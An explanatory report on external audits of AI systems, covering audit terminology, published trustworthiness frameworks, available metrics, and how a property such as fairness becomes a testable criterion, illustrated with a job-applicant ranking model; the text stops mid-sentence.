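# Auditing trustworthy AI systems: which properties an external audit should check and how audit criteria are chosen

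## What an audit is and what it needs before it can start

An external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination by a party independent of both the system's developer and the organisation that uses it. The auditor checks whether the system, or the way its developer works, meets requirements stated in advance, and reports the result. In December 2026 six AI companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but the commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) contain no criteria for those audits.

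Auditing is much older than computing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, traces the word to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which in Roman times meant an official examination of oral accounts. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited statements. Shareholders of large industrial firms had left the business to professional managers and wanted a way to hold them to account. Safety audits grew out of the factories of the same era, after workers formed unions and demanded better conditions. People who ask for an audit of an AI system similarly depend on something they cannot inspect themselves.

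### A model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a model that ranks job applicants. One employer receives 2,000 applications for a group of jobs. The model scores each application, and recruiters read only the 100 highest-scoring ones. The applicants never see their scores, and the employer did not build the model, so both have some reason to want an audit.

This model is a learned system, which means that its way of scoring applications comes from training on data, not from rules someone wrote down. The vendor collected, say, 50,000 past applications, each with a record of whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. During training, a program repeatedly ran applications through the model, compared the scores with the recorded decisions, and slightly adjusted the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. The result is a long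 list of numbers, and an auditor who reads them learns very little about why one applicant ranks above another.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. To check whether it has learned anything more general, the vendor sets aside part of the data before training, perhaps 10,000 of the 50,000 applications, and tests the finished model on this held-out data. If the model agrees with the recruiters on 95% of the training applications and 80% of the held-out ones, 80% is the better estimate of how it will do on new applications.

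That estimate holds only if the held-out applications resemble those the model will process in use. It also fails if the vendor keeps adjusting the model until the held-out score looks good, because the model has then been fitted to the test data. And the score measures agreement with past decisions, so if the recruiters were biased against some group of applicants, a model that copies their bias will score well.

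### The parts of an audit

The standard vocabulary of auditing comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) cover audits of the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO allows auditors to apply the guidelines to other kinds of audit, provided they have the competence needed for the subject.

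ISO defines the scope of an audit as its extent and boundaries. The scope usually specifies the locations, activities and processes that the auditor will examine, and the period covered. The auditee is the organisation, or the part of it, being audited. For a learned system, the scope must also name a version, because the vendor may later retrain the model and change its behaviour. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit, Bogen (2025) recommends that auditors disclose which version they examined.

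Audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They may come from ISO management system standards, statutes and regulations, or the auditee's own policies. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. Each comparison of evidence with a criterion produces a finding of conformity or nonconformity. The auditor then weighs all the findings together, in light of the audit's objectives, to reach a conclusion.

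For the ranking model, one criterion might be that the vendor tests every new version on held-out applications before customers receive it. The auditor asks for the release log and the test records of the past year. The log lists twelve releases but the records cover only ten, so the auditor finds a nonconformity. Its seriousness depends on what the other two releases changed. The lapse is minor if they changed only the layout of the recruiter's screen, but serious if one of them replaced the model, because the vendor then sold an untested product.

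People other than the client who asked for the audit often read its conclusion. Mökander mentions regulators who want to know whether a system is legal, providers who want to reduce their own risks, and outsiders who are deciding whether to deal with a company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system when major risks fell outside the scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in arguing for careful auditors, but her warning is sound. An employer who reads that the ranking model "passed an audit" will probably not guess that the audit covered only data security.

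### Internal, customer and independent audits

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In an internal (first-party) audit, the organisation examines itself or pays someone to do so on its behalf. A customer, or another party with an interest in the organisation, conducts a second-party audit. Independent auditing organisations, such as certification bodies, and government agencies conduct third-party audits. ISO counts customer audits as external, but they are not external in the stricter sense, because the customer uses the system. For example, an employer that has already built its hiring around the ranking model has a stake in the result.

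*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones at the time, and notes that a company has better access to its own material. NTIA still judged internal evaluations insufficient alone, since organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also observes that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outside stakeholders do not regard such audits as credible.

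Independence comes in degrees. According to Bogen, it depends on who decides which systems the inquiry includes, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are disclosed. A firm with no ownership tie to the vendor may still be paid by the vendor, work to a scope the vendor chose, and leave the vendor to decide whether to publish the findings. ISO classifies this as a third-party audit, but it protects the applicants less than the label suggests. Desai adds the case of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design.

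### Evaluation, red-teaming, certification and impact assessment

People use several other words almost interchangeably with "audit", sometimes with good reason. One is "evaluation", which means any structured attempt to measure what a system does or how well it does it. The vendor's 80% on held-out data came from an evaluation that involved no independent party and no requirement that the model could fail. If an outside examiner repeats the measurement and compares the result with a required minimum, the measurement becomes part of an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, and the norms for such audits as not yet well established.

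Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a system into harmful outputs or expose its weak points. Bogen distinguishes two purposes that call for different testers. To discover unforeseen harms, an organisation needs a broad group of people who can use the system freely in realistic ways. To check whether a known safeguard holds, it does better with specialists who know the behaviour they are trying to elicit, and perhaps with a fixed protocol for counting how often they succeed. Only the check on a known safeguard comes close to an audit, because a red team looking for unforeseen harms does not, and should not, work from a list of requirements.

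Certification is a formal statement that something meets a set of requirements. It is commonly based on an audit, and ISO classifies certification audits as third-party audits. But many audits end without a certificate. For example, a regulator may audit a vendor only to decide whether to bring a case. Some recent American proposals would combine auditing and certification. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* described plans for "independent verification organizations", which could certify models against specific claims or requirements.

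In an impact assessment, people work out whom a system may harm and how. NTIA groups the practice with self-assessment. In a summary of a paper on these terms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes assessing potential harms before launch from evaluating actual effects afterwards. While assessing the ranking model, the vendor might realise that applicants with career breaks could lose out. An auditor can turn that concern into a criterion, or simply check that the vendor carried out the assessment.

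A fixed list of requirements gives an audit its force, since an auditee cannot easily dispute a test it knew about in advance. But an auditor who checks only those requirements can pass a system that does harm in a way the list does not cover. Mökander cites work by DeVos and colleagues in which ordinary users identified harmful behaviours that formal testing had missed. Bogen therefore advises that specific tests should not displace broader inquiry.

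### Process audits and technical audits

Mökander divides the AI auditing literature into a broad, process-oriented strand and a narrow, technology-oriented one. A process audit examines how an organisation builds, runs and governs its systems, including how it trains its staff, assembles its datasets, evaluates a system's limitations before release and monitors the system afterwards. A technical audit tests or inspects the system itself, typically by giving it many different inputs and studying the outputs.

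Technical audits of this kind draw heavily on the social sciences, where an "audit study" is a field experiment. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the name. Mökander reports that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. That study tested human employers, but an auditor could use the same design to test the ranking model, submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and comparing their scores.

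The auditor may not need the vendor's permission for this if there is an ordinary way to submit applications and see the results. But a gap in the scores might come from unrepresentative training data or from poor testing before release, and to find out which, the auditor has to look at how the vendor works. A process audit can trace such causes, but it can miss unfair results, since a vendor with tidy records and regular review meetings may still sell a model that ranks people unfairly. Mökander notes from the history of safety auditing that audits can become box-ticking and create a false sense of security. He concludes that a good procedure needs both kinds of examination, and the weaknesses of each kind support his conclusion.

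### Technical, legal and ethical baselines

Every audit needs a baseline, set in advance, against which the auditor compares the object. Mökander also distinguishes three kinds of baseline. A technical baseline consists of specifications for properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety. A legal baseline comes from legislation, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the EU's data protection regulation. An ethical baseline consists of voluntary principles that go beyond what the law requires, set by the company itself or by an outside body. For example, in 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an independent auditor to check its use of AI in drug development against its own published ethics principles.

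Two of Mökander's cases show why the choice matters. In the first, taken from O'Neil, a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and added an alleged criminal offence to her file. Everyone involved, including employers, would have gained from a correct record, and an auditor would need only a technical baseline to fault the error. The second case is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that scraped billions of images from social media without users' consent. The objection was to how the company had built the system and for what purpose, so making the system more accurate would not have resolved it.

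The word "technical" has a different meaning in each of these two divisions, so a technical audit doesn't have to use a technical baseline. It can apply a legal one, since the paired applications described above could supply evidence of unlawful discrimination. A process audit can also apply a legal baseline if the law requires the vendor to keep certain records. The kinds of baseline also overlap in practice, because auditors usually need technical measurements to show that a system is legal, and a system that breaks the law will seldom count as ethical.

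### Reasonable and limited assurance

Audits vary in thoroughness, and accountants have long-established terms for the difference. The international standard for engagements outside financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Accountants working under it call their work an "assurance engagement" and reserve the word "audit" for historical financial information, so an accountant and a computer scientist may use different names for the same examination.

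Reasonable assurance is the higher level. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion in positive form, for instance that the vendor complied with the criteria in all material respects. This opinion is not certain, because auditors work from samples and people can deceive them. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often relying mainly on questions to staff and a review of the figures they provide. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the vendor had failed to comply. A hurried reader can easily confuse the two conclusions. For the ranking model, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might rerun the vendor's held-out tests and trace a sample of the applications back to their source, while one giving limited assurance might read the vendor's test reports and ask about anything odd.

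The level of assurance does not determine how demanding the criteria are. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a model meets a requirement even if almost any model would meet it.

### What the auditor has to settle first

NTIA drew up a list of questions that an audit should answer, beginning with whether the system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it, and whether it performs as claimed. It goes on to the quality of the data, the developer's controls and the documentation. Before an auditor could answer any of these about the ranking model, there would be prior questions to settle with the client:

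- Is the object the model alone, the model together with the recruiters who read the top 100 applications, or the vendor's way of working? Which version, and over what period?
- Is the auditee the vendor, the employer, or both?
- For which jobs, countries and kinds of applicant does the vendor intend the model to work, and do employers in fact use it for others?
- What should a good ranking predict: the decisions of past recruiters, or how well people did once hired?
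- Which properties will the auditor check, and does the baseline for each come from a specification, a law or a voluntary principle?
- What result would count as a failure? Bogen recommends fixing this before the test, since afterwards it is tempting to find that whatever came out was acceptable.
- Will the auditor see only scores, or also the training data, the system's logs and the staff? Who picks the applications for the test?
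- Will the conclusion give reasonable or limited assurance?
- Who pays, what other business does the auditor have with the vendor, and may the auditor publish an unfavourable finding?
- Who will read the report, and what change to the model would make it out of date?

Some of these can be negotiated, but others depend on whether the vendor kept records, perhaps years before anyone thought of an audit. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo independent assessment. They distinguish it from transparency (the availability of information about the system) and explainability (whether people can follow how it reaches its decisions). A model whose workings nobody can explain may still be auditable if the vendor has kept its documentation, its logs and a traceable history of its data. ISO therefore places a feasibility check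 before audit planning. If the vendor of the ranking model discarded the applications used to train it, an auditor can still test the scores but cannot promise a conclusion about where the data came from.

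## Which properties the main lists propose to check

An auditor deciding which properties of a system to examine can start from a published list. A trustworthiness property is a quality that a system should have to deserve reliance, such as robustness, fairness or transparency. Public bodies, research institutes and certifiers have all published lists of these properties, which resemble one another because many share a source. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that the general frameworks they examined either drew on the European Union's seven requirements of 2019 or overlapped heavily with them. Most of the lists are written for developers, though, so an external auditor who uses one needs to know its intended purpose.

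### The lists and their purposes

According to its web page summary, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements that a system should meet. These are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness (including diversity and non-discrimination), the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up, presented the guidelines on 8 April that year after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft.

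The group also wrote a list of questions about these requirements and asked organisations to try it out. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the final version appeared in July 2020. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, is labelled "for self assessment" on its cover. Developers and deployers answer the questions about their own systems and don't have to show the answers to anyone outside the organisation. An external auditor can treat a completed ALTAI as evidence to check, like any other internal record. The guidelines and ALTAI are both voluntary. The EU's 2024 AI Act recommends the seven principles, but its binding duties follow a different list.

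The US Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, which for NIST includes managing harmful bias. NIST considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness, so it draws them as the base for the other characteristics.

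NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, as the framework's status page confirms. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These topics are related to fairness and effects on society, though none is a named characteristic in the framework, so an auditor who cites the framework should say which version. NIST is also preparing a profile (a version of the guidance adapted to one field) for operators of critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

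*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), is written for developers and for people who assess others' systems, including auditors. It adapts the EU list into six dimensions: reliability, safety and security, data protection, fairness, transparency, and autonomy and control. These are divided into 19 risk areas. Reliability, for example, covers errors on ordinary inputs, errors on disturbed inputs, inputs the system should refuse to process, the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, and changes over time. Every dimension except autonomy and control has a risk area for changes over time, because a system that passes today may fail after its data or surroundings change.

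The catalogue leaves out code quality and hardware security, which are not specific to AI, so an auditor has to check them by other means. The German original dates from July 2021 and the English translation from January 2023, so both refer to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. A system that satisfies the catalogue may not satisfy the final law.

The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting CVs. According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025), those duties cover risk mitigation, documentation, information for users, high-quality datasets, activity tracking, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. McCormack and Bendechache add that providers must document measures and thresholds for robustness. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards to make these duties more precise. One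 draft, on human oversight, is listed in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN published it on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Auditors can use the draft to anticipate the final standard, but the text may still change.

Certifiers also write their own lists. Know Center, a research company in Graz, Austria, has applied its criteria for a "Trustworthy AI" seal since 1 April 2026. Besides common criteria such as data protection, fairness and human oversight, they include digital sovereignty, economics, sustainability and "digital humanism", the idea that AI should serve people. Digital sovereignty means, among other things, that the research takes place in Europe and that the applicant avoids dependence on individual large technology corporations. Not all of these criteria could serve as requirements.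 The economics entry consists only of the claim that more autonomous processes raise productivity, so it is hard to see how a system could fail it.

The seal lasts 24 months. Know Center assesses a system during the research or prototype phase. After that, the applicant monitors itself at intervals and confirms that it is doing so, so a customer who sees the seal late in that period is relying largely on the applicant's own checks.

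### How the lists correspond

A dash in the table below means that a list has no heading or named subject for that property, although the text under another heading may mention it.

| Property | High-Level Expert Group on AI | NIST | Poretschkin and colleagues | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Know Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Reliability | Accuracy | — |
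| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Reliability | Robustness | Data protection and security |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Safety and security | Risk mitigation | Data protection and security |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Safety and security; partly reliability | Cybersecurity | Data protection and security |
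| Privacy and data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Data protection | Dataset quality | Data protection and security; digital sovereignty |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness | Documentation of accuracy by group and of discriminatory impacts | Transparency, explainability and fairness |
| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Documentation; information for users | Transparency, explainability and fairness |
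| Explainability | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | — | Transparency, explainability and fairness |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | — | Autonomy and control | Human oversight | Human oversight and decision-making |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Transparency (auditability only) | Documentation; activity tracking | — |
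| Effects on society and the environment | Societal and environmental well-being | — | — | — | Sustainability; economics; digital humanism |

Two lists can use the same word with different meanings. NIST puts adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, under security, while the Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues puts them under reliability, together with accidental noise. An auditor who takes reliability from NIST and security from the Fraunhofer catalogue could therefore leave these attacks out of both checks.

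### What the properties mean and what an auditor can observe

*Performance* is how well a system does its task under the conditions of its intended use. NIST separates accuracy, the closeness of results to the true values, from reliability, the ability to work as required for a given time under given conditions. An auditor can measure the rate of each type of error on test data that resemble real use. The model that ranks job applicants can leave a suitable person out of the top 100 or put an unsuitable person in, and recruiters will notice only the second error.

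*Robustness* is the ability to keep up that performance when circumstances vary. NIST defines it broadly, to include uses that nobody anticipated. Poretschkin and colleagues define it more narrowly, as outputs staying consistent after small changes to an input the system is supposed to handle. They deal separately with inputs from outside the application domain (the defined range of situations in which a system is meant to work), which they expect the system to detect. An auditor could convert 200 CVs from one file format to another and count how many applicants move into or out of the top 100. If the vendor built the model for English-language CVs, the auditor could also submit one in Polish. Poretschkin and colleagues would expect the model to flag it, so a low score with no warning would be a fault.

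*Safety* concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. It hardly arises for the ranking model, but it would be the main concern in an audit of a self-driving car's pedestrian detector, which may miss someone because of a little noise in the image. The auditor can look at simulation tests, incident records, and whether the car slows down when the detector fails.

*Security* is protection against people who attack a system on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, November 2026), a NIST draft, sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), evasion (crafting inputs that a trained model misjudges), breaches of privacy, and abuse. A job applicant attempts evasion by adding keywords in white text on a white page, where a recruiter can't see them. An auditor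 can try the same trick and count how often it works, but the count covers only the attacks tried. McCormack and Bendechache report that Abramson measured how often malicious programs gained access with credentials they had made themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues later pointed out that this measure misses attacks that use genuine credentials stolen from trusted participants.

*Privacy* covers people's control over information about themselves, and their freedom from intrusion. Poretschkin and colleagues add trade secrets to their data protection dimension. Auditors can check what personal data an organisation holds and who has access, or test whether the system leaks information about people in its training data. One of the few exact measures is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Let M be a procedure that adds some randomness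 to its results, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

With ε = 0.1, including a person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε = 3, the limit is about 20, which is much weaker protection. A lower ε requires more randomness, which reduces accuracy.

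In the Fraunhofer catalogue, *fairness* means that a system does not put individuals at an unjustified disadvantage. The EU requirement also covers access for people with disabilities and the involvement of those affected. NIST warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be unfair if some people cannot use it. An auditor can compare selection rates or error rates between groups, or submit paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

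These measurements may conflict. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 applicants belong to group A and 1,500 to group B, with 100 well-qualified people in each group. If the model puts 5% of each group into the top 100, it selects 25 people from A and 75 from B. If everyone selected is well qualified, a qualified person from A has a 25% chance of being selected and one from B has a 75% chance. Giving qualified people equal chances would mean selecting 50 from each group, which is 10% of A but only 3.3% of B. For such reasons, AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* rejects "getting rid of bias" as a policy goal and asks policymakers to choose openly which biases to accept, a choice an auditor needs before testing.

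*Transparency* (available information) and *explainability* (decisions that people can follow) are separate properties, and NIST adds interpretability as a third. In NIST's division, transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did and what the result means to the user. An auditor can check transparency by finding out whether applicants learn that a model scored them and whether the vendor's documents are complete. The auditor can also test the system's explanations. If the system attributes a low score to a missing certificate, the auditor can add the certificate to a copy of the application and score it again. An unchanged score would suggest that the explanation is wrong.

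Many researchers instead ask users how much they trust a system after seeing its explanations. McCormack and Bendechache report that trust tends to rise with better explanations but also depends on social and organisational factors. Users' trust is weak evidence for an audit because a convincing explanation can be false.

*Human oversight* means that people can understand, correct and stop a system. The EU guidelines mention several arrangements, including having a person take part in each decision, supervise the system's operation, or decide whether to use it at all. Recruiters who read the top 100 applications make the final choice among those but never see the other 1,900, so they cannot correct a score that is too low. An auditor could check in the logs how often anyone opens a lower-ranked application, and ask whether recruiters have the training and time to disagree with the model.

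*Accountability* means that someone answers for what a system does and remedies any harm it causes. Auditors can look for a named person with authority over the system, a complaints procedure that applicants can find, and records of what happened to earlier complaints.

### Where the lists disagree

The EU list includes effects on society and the environment as a requirement. The Fraunhofer catalogue, which adapts the EU list, has no dimension for them, and this omission fits its focus on individual products. An auditor of one vendor can measure the electricity used to train a model, but an audit of a single system cannot settle whether ranking software makes it harder for older people to find work, because that depends on how many employers buy such software and how they use it.

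However, an audit that leaves these effects out may ignore people who never use the system, such as recruiters whose jobs disappear. An audit could include the effects that an auditor can trace to the system, such as energy use, and leave the others to regulators and researchers. Even then, a measure may be indirect. According to McCormack and Bendechache, the AI Act suggests counting the arithmetic operations used in training as an alternative to estimating energy consumption. That count does not reflect the hardware's efficiency or the source of the electricity.

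The lists also differ on what they apply accountability to. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' definition of a responsible AI system includes ensuring auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use. McCormack and Bendechache summarise the EU requirement as designing systems that people can audit and hold accountable for their decisions. NIST also expects the setting outside the system to be considered, including the role of the people involved. The Fraunhofer catalogue leaves out accountability and includes auditability as part of transparency.

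Distinguishing records from responsibility resolves much of this disagreement. A log of decisions is a feature of a system that an auditor can inspect. But a model cannot pay compensation or be dismissed, so accountability in the ordinary sense belongs to an organisation and the people in it. A technical audit can establish that the ranking model records every score, but checking whether anyone investigates complaints requires a process audit.

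Explainability may be worth having for its own sake or because it helps with something else. NIST lists it as a separate characteristic but justifies it partly by its uses, since explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. The EU guidelines require explanations suited to the person concerned. Poretschkin and colleagues cover both purposes by separating transparency for users and affected people from transparency for experts.

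The purpose of an explanation affects what an auditor may accept in its place. If it is meant to help experts find faults, extensive testing that finds the same faults might be enough. But a good average test result is not much use to a rejected applicant who wants to contest a decision. Explanations therefore have a value that testing does not replace in systems that decide about people, though they may be only a convenience in a machine that sorts screws.

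### Which properties have established measures

McCormack and Bendechache examined which of the EU's seven requirements researchers knew how to evaluate. Their main search returned 971 papers, and after screening these and following up citations, they based their findings on 63 publications. They use "metric" to mean a quantity typically calculated from interactions with the system, which is a stricter standard than a questionnaire.

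Fairness had by far the most metrics, and even some proposed thresholds, for instance for loan decisions. Technical robustness and safety also had several metrics, and privacy and transparency had a handful. No metrics were found in the literature for human agency and oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being, only considerations and questions.

Coverage was also uneven within the requirements. Most of the fairness work dealt with predictions in areas such as lending, healthcare and the risk of reoffending. The survey found standards for accessible design but no established metrics, and ALTAI has just one general question on the participation of affected people. For transparency, the survey described as a starting point an index by Bommasani and colleagues, which scores developers of large models on the information they make public. Bommasani and colleagues found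 almost no public information about the models' effects on markets and individuals after release.

The gaps may be somewhat smaller than they look. The search terms included "bias", "fairness", "explainability" and "transparency", but not "robustness", "safety", "privacy", "oversight" or "accountability". This favours papers on fairness, and tracing citations would only partly correct for it. The result also dates from 2024. But the search would have to have missed many papers for a field where it found none to be mature, so the broad ranking is probably right.

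Choosing among the many metrics is hard. In many of the papers, researchers devised a metric to show that their own method worked and did not explain why they preferred it to others. The survey also describes work on mortgage lending by Lee and Floridi, who found no existing fairness metric that suited their case and built a new one. An auditor who picks a metric because it is well known may be measuring the wrong thing.

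McCormack and Bendechache conclude that the field needs standard metrics calculated from a system's behaviour, because they think manual assessment cannot cope with the complexity of AI. This is a good argument for robustness, where an auditor may need thousands of tests, but it is less convincing for accountability. An auditor cannot learn who deals with a complaint from the ranking model's scores, however many applications they submit, but might find out by spending an afternoon reading the complaints file.

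### Privacy against fairness

Desirable properties can conflict. Poretschkin and colleagues mention that publishing all of a model's settings makes it more transparent but may give attackers new openings. Such conflicts are not inevitable. Some researchers in the survey found that robustness and fairness improved together, and Kozodoi and colleagues found that a lender could make credit scoring fairer at little cost in profit. But measuring fairness by group often conflicts with privacy.

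If the vendor of the ranking model never asks applicants about their ethnicity, this protects their privacy, because nobody can leak or misuse data that the vendor does not have. But the auditor then cannot calculate selection rates by ethnic group. The auditor could guess ethnicity from names and postcodes, but the guesses will sometimes be wrong, and they create sensitive data about people who never agreed to it. A voluntary questionnaire avoids guessing, but applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who reply. Paired fictitious applications need no data about real people, but they test only whether the model reacts to a name. They would not detect a model that penalises career breaks, when these are more common in one group.

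Even if the vendor has the data, protecting it can make the result less accurate. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 applicants belong to a small minority and two of them reach the top 100. Their selection rate is 5%, the same as for all applicants. To protect individuals, the vendor gives the auditor only counts with random noise added. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, because adding or removing one applicant changes a count by at most one. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The auditor might easily receive a count of zero or five instead of two, which would put the selection rate at 0% or 12.5%. For a group of 1,000 applicants with 50 in the top 100, the same noise typically keeps the rate between about 4.7% and 5.3%. The noise therefore distorts the rates of the smallest groups most. NIST also notes that when data are sparse,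 privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness.

The auditor cannot calculate which property should give way. According to NIST, the choice depends on the values at stake in the context, and whoever makes it should do so openly and give reasons. The auditor then has to report which groups were compared, how group membership was determined, how many people were missing, and how much uncertainty the privacy protection added. The report should also name who accepted the compromise. For the ranking model, the auditor might report that 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants had stated their ethnicity, that selection rates for the two largest groups differed by less than one percentage point, and that the data supported no conclusion about groups with fewer than 100 members. If the auditor wrote only "no evidence of unfairness", the statement would be true, but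 readers would assume it also covered the small groups.

### A fixed core or a choice by risk

A fixed list of properties makes audits comparable. If one vendor's audit covered fairness and a competitor's did not, an employer who knows only that both passed cannot choose sensibly between them. A fixed list also prevents a vendor that expects to do badly on some property from arguing that the property is irrelevant. Know Center's list is fixed in that the same headings apply to every applicant.

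The argument for choosing properties case by case is that systems and their dangers differ. NIST observes that its characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues would first describe the conditions in which a system will operate, including its users, location, data and tasks, and use that description to determine what the design needs. McCormack and Bendechache want regulators in each sector to develop the measures and thresholds, because those that suit a medical device will not suit a lending algorithm.

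Poretschkin and colleagues combine the approaches. Their assessors consider all six dimensions, rate the damage that a failure in each could cause as low, medium or high, and then drop the dimensions rated low. They can drop fairness if a system neither processes personal data nor significantly affects people, which may be true of some industrial applications. However, they always have to assess reliability. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if a system's mistakes could do no harm, it could be replaced with a generator of random outputs, and there would be no point in assessing it. Assessing the other dimensions is also only meaningful if the system works at a basic level.

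This seems the best of the options, provided that the auditor publishes the reasons for each omission. A rating of "low" depends on how people use the system, and that can change. For example, fairness becomes relevant to software that looks for scratches on car bodies if the factory starts using its counts to judge the workers on each shift. The auditee also should not make the choice alone, because it has an interest in a short list. For the ranking model, one sentence is enough to justify leaving out physical safety, but it would be hard to justify leaving out fairness in a system that helps decide who gets a job.

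## How a property is turned into a criterion an auditor can apply

To check the ranking model for fairness, an auditor has to turn that property into a criterion the model could fail, then compare the evidence with it. *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (Schmitz, Akila and colleagues, 2022) reported that more than 20 fairness metrics had been proposed, but that no official body had said which to use in a given case or what range of results to accept.

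### From a harm to a criterion

The auditor and the client can start by naming the harm they fear. For the ranking model, it might be that well-qualified people from a smaller group of applicants score too low for any recruiter to read their applications. Naming the harm also means deciding which disadvantages are acceptable. In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues say that an insurance premium that depends on age may be appropriate, because age can be related to cost, but they consider it undesirable for car insurance premiums to depend on gender. Similarly, an employer hiring drivers can turn down people without a licence, but would need a good reason to turn down people with a career break.

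The next step is to find the aspect of fairness that bears on the harm. Here it is a well-qualified person's chance of being selected, so equal selection rates would be the wrong thing to check. In the earlier example, groups A and B each had 100 well-qualified applicants, but equal selection rates gave those in A only a third of the chance that those in B had.

The auditor then needs an indicator, or something to measure. A suitable one is the share of well-qualified applicants in each group who reach the top 100. Counting who reached the top 100 is easy, but someone has to judge who is well qualified. The vendor's records show only whom recruiters invited in the past, and those recruiters may have been biased. The auditor could instead ask two experienced recruiters to rate the applications without seeing names or scores, but would still face the question of whether the ratings measure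 suitability (construct validity). At five minutes per application, 2,000 applications would take each recruiter about 170 hours, so the client will be tempted to choose a cheaper indicator.

An auditor needs a threshold to separate a pass from a failure, and could start from the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The auditor could apply the same 80% to the shares of well-qualified people, but would have to justify doing so, because the rule is about selection rates. If everyone in the top 100 is well qualified, a result of 45 people from A and 55 from B would pass, since 45 is 82% of 55. A result of 44 and 56 would fail, at 79%.

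Thresholds should also depend on what is at stake. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German roadmap for AI standards that recommends a machine translation score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. This commonly used score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the output matches a human translation.

The last step is a rule for what evidence suffices. Without one, the vendor could pass by offering the auditor a convenient month of applications. The rule should name the version of the model, say who picks the applications and how to settle disagreements between the recruiters, and set a minimum size for each group, which is a statistical question. It should also say what happens if a group is too small. The finished criterion might read:

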